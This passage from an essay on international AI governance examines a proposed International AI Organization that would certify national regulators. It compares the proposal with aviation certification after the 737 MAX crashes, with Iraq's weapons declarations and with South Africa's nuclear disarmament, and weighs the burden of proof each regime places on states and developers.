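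States control their own airspace, so China could ground the 737 MAX without the FAA's agreement or a ruling from ICAO. Distrust of the FAA also continued after the emergency. The EU's aviation agency, EASA, did its own extended review of the design, and its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) set conditions for flights in Europe about two months after the FAA had lifted its grounding order. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the international panel's findings a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy among regulators.

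ICAO's audits could hardly have prevented any of this, because they cover a state's laws, staff and procedures, not the software in one aircraft. Two crashes of the same new aircraft model alerted other governments. They may get no such warning about AI. If a language model helped someone make a biological weapon, investigators might never find out which model it was, or that a model was involved.

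### A certificate for countries

Trager and colleagues propose copying the aviation arrangement for civilian AI. They would create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify countries rather than companies. The IAIO would certify a country if it had adopted the international standards in its own law and could reliably enforce them. Participating countries would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them specialised chips.

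| Who has to prove something | What | To whom | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a powerful model | Evaluated risks, secure systems, a record of compliance | Its own national regulator | No licence |
| Operator of a large data centre | The chips it has bought, its security, reports on customers who train powerful models | Its own national regulator | Penalties or loss of the licence |
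| Country | Adopted standards and a regulator able to enforce them | IAIO | No certificate |
| Seller of an AI product abroad | A supply chain that uses AI only from certified countries | The importing country | No sale |

The first three rows follow the text of the proposal. The last is an inference, because the proposal does not specify who would have to prove where the AI came from.

The licences would be stricter than the AI Act, which lets Cedar release its model without permission. Trager and colleagues give 10^24 training operations as a possible threshold, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Training Cedar's model took 18 times as many operations. The protein model ESM3 would also be just above the 10^24 threshold, though the licences are meant for models that could threaten public safety.

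The IAIO could assess a country by its results as well as its laws. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, already checks whether governments achieve 11 defined outcomes. An IAIO auditor could ask Cedar's regulator how many Model Reports it read last year, which ones it rejected, and why it accepted a safety margin of six points. A small country without the necessary experts could let the IAIO monitor its companies directly but keep the power to punish them itself.

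Certification could require a country to write the import and export bans into its own law. Governments are normally tempted to leave sanctions to others, because sanctions cost money and benefit everyone. If the bans are already law, a government has to make an effort to avoid enforcing them. Trager and colleagues concede that this requirement makes the agreement harder to start, and that the agreement could unravel if one of the largest markets left.

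Suppose Cedar is based in Texas and the United States loses its certificate. Japan would then have to block Cedar's model even if Cedar had broken no rule. That would be hard on Cedar, but it would give Cedar and every other careful American developer a reason to lobby for a better regulator. Under the AI Act, by contrast, Cedar is responsible only for its own conduct.

The main reason for certifying countries is to protect secrets. A foreign inspector who examined Cedar's training methods might take them home, so Cedar's own regulator can examine them instead, acting as what Trager and colleagues call a "firewall". Some information would still have to be shared to write the standards. If a new method made training ten times more efficient, a model as good as Cedar's would need only 1.8 × 10^24 operations, and a fixed compute threshold could miss it. The IAIO would therefore have to learn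 that efficiency had improved. Regulators could estimate the improvement from the compute and the benchmark scores without seeing the method, but a government may not want to reveal even that its developers have made such an advance.

The proposal's evidence from other industries is encouraging but weak. Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year of the Chicago Convention, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better engines, radar and weather forecasts must account for much of the fall. The share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but according to the report, it is hard to measure whether money laundering has decreased.

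### Objections since 2023

The import ban would require proof that many honest companies could not provide. Suppose a furniture maker in Vietnam designs chairs with ordinary software, and one of the software's suppliers wrote some code with a model from an uncertified country. To sell chairs in Japan, the furniture maker would have to prove that no such model had contributed at any point, which is nearly impossible. The proposal limits the ban to "relevant" AI products, and a workable version would have to define these narrowly. The definition could cover models and services built directly on them, where customs officers or regulators have some chance of finding out who trained the model. Trager and colleagues think that export controls would also have to change before they worked well for software.

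Verifying that a developer trained a model on the hardware it declared is also harder than the proposal assumes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international proposals as conceptual or at an early stage of negotiation, and notes that they rely on tools that do not yet exist in a form good enough for governance. These include meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a company trained its model. Until such tools exist, a national regulator will depend largely on the developer's records, and an IAIO auditor will depend on the regulator.

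Other critics doubt that governments will agree at all. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the United States should concentrate on its domestic rules, because rivalry with China leaves little room for cooperation. It predicts that private governance bodies will work across borders more easily than governments. A private body could test models in several countries, but it could not close a market to a developer that refused the tests. The argument for starting with domestic rules is stronger. Trager and colleagues partly share it, since the IAIO would have nothing to certify in a country without a regulator.

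*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that expects many overlapping institutions instead of one central body. Some of that work contrasts today's disagreement about AI's risks with the unified response to the bombing of Hiroshima. This is a serious objection to the IAIO, because a minimum standard for biological risk requires governments to agree that the risk is real. But the certificates could start among a few like-minded countries, as Trager and colleagues suggest. These countries would share information more readily, although outsiders might see the certificates as a disguised trade barrier.

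*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national AI governance, already compares countries from the outside. Its criteria for cross-border enforcement include whether a country's accreditation body has joined an international recognition arrangement and whether the country has signed an agreement on AI with another regulator. The data for these criteria come from public searches, which can show that a government signed an agreement but not whether its officials would notice that Cedar had skipped a test. Certification would need auditors with access to the regulator's files.

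### Iraq's accounts

After the 1991 Gulf War, Security Council resolution 687 required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, then let international inspectors supervise their destruction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, dealt with the nuclear programme. An embargo on Iraqi exports would last until the Council agreed that Iraq had complied. Any of the five permanent members could veto that decision, so Iraq bore the burden of persuading each of them.

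Iraq made its own task much harder. It concealed its biological weapons programme until 1995. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed many weapons without inspectors or adequate records, and so lost the best evidence that it had complied.

In November 2002 the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441 (2002)* gave Iraq 30 days to provide a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of its weapons programmes. Iraq submitted about 12,000 pages. On 19 December the inspectors told the Council that the declaration contained little new information, according to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam*. The same day Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, called the gaps in it "another material breach".

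Under the resolution, a further material breach required both false statements or omissions and a failure to cooperate fully. Powell's conclusion therefore depended on treating the gaps as a refusal to cooperate. But a government that had destroyed its weapons without keeping records would have left gaps even in an honest declaration.

| Item | Iraq's account | What inspectors could not reconcile |
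|---|---|---|
| Chemical bombs, 1983–88 | It used about 19,500 | An air force document indicated about 13,000, which left 6,500 unexplained |
| Anthrax | It made about 8,500 litres and destroyed what remained in 1991 | No convincing evidence of the destruction, and signs that it had made more |
| VX, a nerve agent | It made a small, unstable quantity and destroyed it | Documents suggesting a purer and more stable product |

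Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, said in January 2003 that Iraq still did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament, though it was giving inspectors prompt access to sites. In February he warned the Security Council not to conclude that weapons existed merely because Iraq could not account for them, though he could not exclude the possibility. On 7 March he said the remaining work would take months. By then Iraq was destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

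A working paper by Blix's inspectors that month was less cautious about anthrax. Based on what they knew about Iraq's production, the inspectors stated a strong presumption that about 10,000 litres had not been destroyed and might still exist. Iraq had to rebut that presumption, but it had poured the anthrax that could have served as evidence into the ground 12 years earlier.

Iraq tried to demonstrate compliance by digging up bomb fragments at an old destruction site and offering to measure how much anthrax it had dumped. Blix replied that even a good measurement would not show how much Iraq had produced.

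A hypothetical example illustrates his objection. Suppose a state made 10,000 bombs, used 6,000 and destroyed the other 4,000, so none are left. Its records are poor, and the three figures have standard errors of 500, 300 and 400. The best estimate of what remains is zero, with a standard error of √(500² + 300² + 400²), or about 700. A 95% confidence interval therefore reaches almost 1,400 bombs. If the state digs up every fragment and proves that it destroyed exactly 4,000, the upper end falls only to about 1,100. Honest cooperation cannot bring it to zero, because an inspection in 2003 cannot improve production records from the 1980s.

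Neither resolution set a standard of proof. A demand for a "complete" account comes close to requiring certainty, and Iraq would have failed such a test even if the inspectors had thought it 90% likely that nothing was left.

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003 without a new resolution authorising the invasion. When the Council adopted resolution 1441, the American representative had said that nothing in it constrained a state from acting to enforce UN resolutions, according to the United Nations press release. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of investigators, reported that it had found no stockpiles and that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. Over the following years, American troops found about 5,000 chemical munitions, all made before 1991. These were leftovers rather than an active arsenal, but they show that even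 a truthful Iraqi official could not have accounted for every shell.

Some Iraqis also withheld evidence from the inspectors out of fear. An Iraqi scientist later told investigators that her staff had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces and kept quiet because they were afraid of his reaction. Saddam himself had a reason to leave some doubt, since he wanted Iran to think Iraq was stronger than it was. The inspectors could not see these motives, and the government had lied to them for years, so their suspicion was reasonable, though they were wrong about the stockpiles.

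### South Africa's dismantled bombs

South Africa also destroyed its weapons before any inspector saw them, and still convinced the IAEA that they were gone. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and agreed to full inspections that September. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), an article in the agency's journal, describes how inspectors first checked the declared nuclear material. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built nuclear bombs and taken them apart. The IAEA then added weapons experts to its team.

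Sources differ on the number of bombs because South Africa had finished six and was still working on a seventh. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* (Pabian, 1995) counts six, while the IAEA article gives seven.

South Africa's government invited the IAEA to all the sites of its former programme, according to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023). It also opened closed plants and old operating records, as von Baeckmann and colleagues report. Inspectors used these records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the country's pilot plant could have made, and the estimate was consistent with the amount in storage. By 1995 the IAEA was satisfied that South Africa had accounted for its nuclear material and ended the programme, according to South African History Online's *SA signs Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*.

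Openness explains much of the difference from Iraq, but South Africa's disarmament was also easier to prove. It had melted down the bombs and kept the uranium, which inspectors could weigh, whereas Iraq had poured its anthrax into the soil. South Africa also had time, and no one was threatening to invade if its figures didn't match.

South Africa's government said it had destroyed all the components, including drawings and computer software, according to the archived note *South Africa* (2023). This claim was as hard to check as Iraq's, because inspectors could not establish that nobody had kept a copy. The IAEA could accept this uncertainty because nobody could use the drawings to make a bomb without uranium.

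A trained AI model is more like the drawing. At two bytes per parameter, Cedar's 200 billion parameters take up 400 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. If a treaty required Cedar's government to delete the model, it could not prove that every copy was gone. Chips are easier to inspect because they are physical and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. An inspector who knows where the chips are can at least limit how many copies of a model a state could run, or how large a new one it could train.

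### Five conditions

The EU can require developers to prove compliance because it has a regulator with access, a sanction, a court, rules that protect secrets, and the consent of its member states. The other regimes have some of these in different forms.

| Condition | EU AI Act | Aviation | Proposed IAIO | Iraq | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator with access | The Commission, for models on the EU market | Home authority, which ICAO audits | Home regulator, which the IAIO audits | UN inspectors, whom Iraq often obstructed | IAEA, by agreement and invitation |
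| Sanction | Fines and withdrawal | Loss of access to airspace | Trade bans | Embargo, then invasion | Possible referral to the Security Council |
| Court | Court of Justice | National courts, and a route to the International Court of Justice for states | Not specified | None | None for the findings |
| Protection of secrets | Confidentiality rules | Designs stay mostly with the home authority | Home regulator as a firewall | Weak | South Africa had destroyed its weapon designs |
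| Consent | Member states agreed, and providers choose to sell | Treaty | Voluntary, with trade pressure | Imposed after a defeat | Voluntary |

In the last months of inspections in Iraq, inspectors had some of the most intrusive access any state has faced, but more visits could not fill the gaps in Iraq's old records. The problem was worse because no court or other independent body could decide whether 6,500 missing bombs were a hidden arsenal or bad bookkeeping. Cedar, by contrast, could challenge a fine before judges.

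States can take aviation disputes to court, but the process is slow. In 2017 several of Qatar's neighbours closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft, and Qatar complained to ICAO's governing council. Three years later the International Court of Justice decided only that the council could hear the complaint. A developer whose country lost its AI certificate would need a faster remedy, perhaps a panel of technical experts with a deadline of a few months.

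Weak protection of secrets can also ruin inspections. In 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the first UN inspection commission in Iraq to eavesdrop on the government. Iraq had already stopped cooperating, but the reports gave every other state a reason to be wary of inspectors. A leaked AI training method could be worth billions to a competitor, so a government would probably admit foreign auditors to its regulator's offices long before Cedar's.

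Consent affects how much proof a regime can ask for. Boeing accepts a heavy burden of proof because its customers could not fly an uncertified aircraft, and South Africa accepted one because it wanted the world to believe it had dismantled its nuclear weapons. A state that is forced to comply may disclose only enough to avoid punishment, as Iraq did for years.

### Why the allocation could work between states

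Each government would keep the burden of proof on its own developers and would have to show other governments only that its regulator works. Supporters therefore do not need to ask the United States to let Chinese inspectors into Cedar, or China to let Americans into its laboratories. A working regulator is far easier to demonstrate than the absence of hidden weapons, because it has laws, a budget, staff and a record of decisions, which an auditor can sample.

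The EU already has a version of this among its 27 members. The other members rely on Belgium's authority to supervise Alder, for example. If Austria keeps failing to appoint its authority, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice. The Commission has to prove the failure and may not rely on presumptions, although a state cannot defeat solid evidence simply by denying it. Under the IAIO, the burden of persuasion would instead fall on the country seeking a certificate. This would be tolerable because a country that left the auditors in doubt would lose some trade and could apply again.

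The sanction also requires no international enforcement body. Japan can refuse an American AI model at its own border, just as China grounded the MAX without anyone's permission. The MAX case suggests that the system can survive a failure by the home regulator. Other authorities stopped trusting the MAX's certificate and did more of their own checks, but continued to accept most American aircraft. A trade agreement also offers governments access to markets, which they want. Trager and colleagues connect this with research finding that treaties with a trade component are more likely to achieve their aims.

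### Why it could fail

After the MAX crashes, states grounded that one type of aircraft. No state declared that the FAA as a whole had failed ICAO's standards and barred American airlines, although the panel had found serious weaknesses in the FAA's oversight. The FAA has downgraded other countries, including India in 2014, Thailand in 2015 and Mexico in 2021. A sanction against a whole country seems usable mainly by powerful states against less powerful ones. It would be hardest to use against the United States and China, where the most advanced AI developers are. A sanction against a single AI model, similar to the grounding of the MAX, is more credible.

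Trager and colleagues exclude from their proposal AI that governments build for the armed forces or intelligence services, because they expect arms control to take longer. A country could therefore have an excellent civilian regulator and pass every audit while training a more dangerous model in a military laboratory, and outsiders could not easily tell. Schwab and colleagues left defence out of their survey of AI rules because many of the documents are unpublished, and a researcher cannot distinguish an unpublished rule from one that does not exist. An inspector would have the same difficulty distinguishing a secret training run from no run at all, and the government would have every reason to hide one.

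Such a run might be hard to notice. The 10,000 chips that could train Cedar's model in 42 days draw about 7 megawatts at 700 watts each, which is less than 4% of the load in a data centre that legitimately uses 200 megawatts. Inspectors might find the run with meters on the chips, but that technology isn't ready. Without it, a government accused of hiding a run would have to prove that it hadn't, and missing computer logs could damage its case as much as missing bombs damaged Iraq's.

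Rivalry also weakens the reward for complying. All the major powers want safe airliners, and the countries with nuclear weapons want to keep others from getting them. Trager and colleagues concede that the interests of powerful states diverge more over AI. They also treat certification as necessary but not sufficient for buying advanced chips. China could therefore build a regulator and submit it to audits, and the United States could still refuse to sell it chips for strategic reasons. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International AI Governance* lists fear of unfair outcomes among the main ways competition limits cooperation.

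The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only of states without nuclear weapons, and it lets the five states it recognises as nuclear powers keep theirs. An AI agreement that similarly exempted the leading states would leave out most of the models that worry other states.

Governments could reduce the problem by separating the promise to test and license models sold abroad from the promise that no secret model exists. The United States could demonstrate that it keeps the first promise, and an auditor could check this from the regulator's files, but it could not demonstrate the second in the same way. An agreement could make trade depend only on the first and leave the second to intelligence services and, eventually, chip inspections. Cedar would then not automatically lose its market in Japan because a military laboratory was missing a record. The agreement would cover fewer dangerous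 models, but countries could stay in it without having to prove that they had no secret ones.
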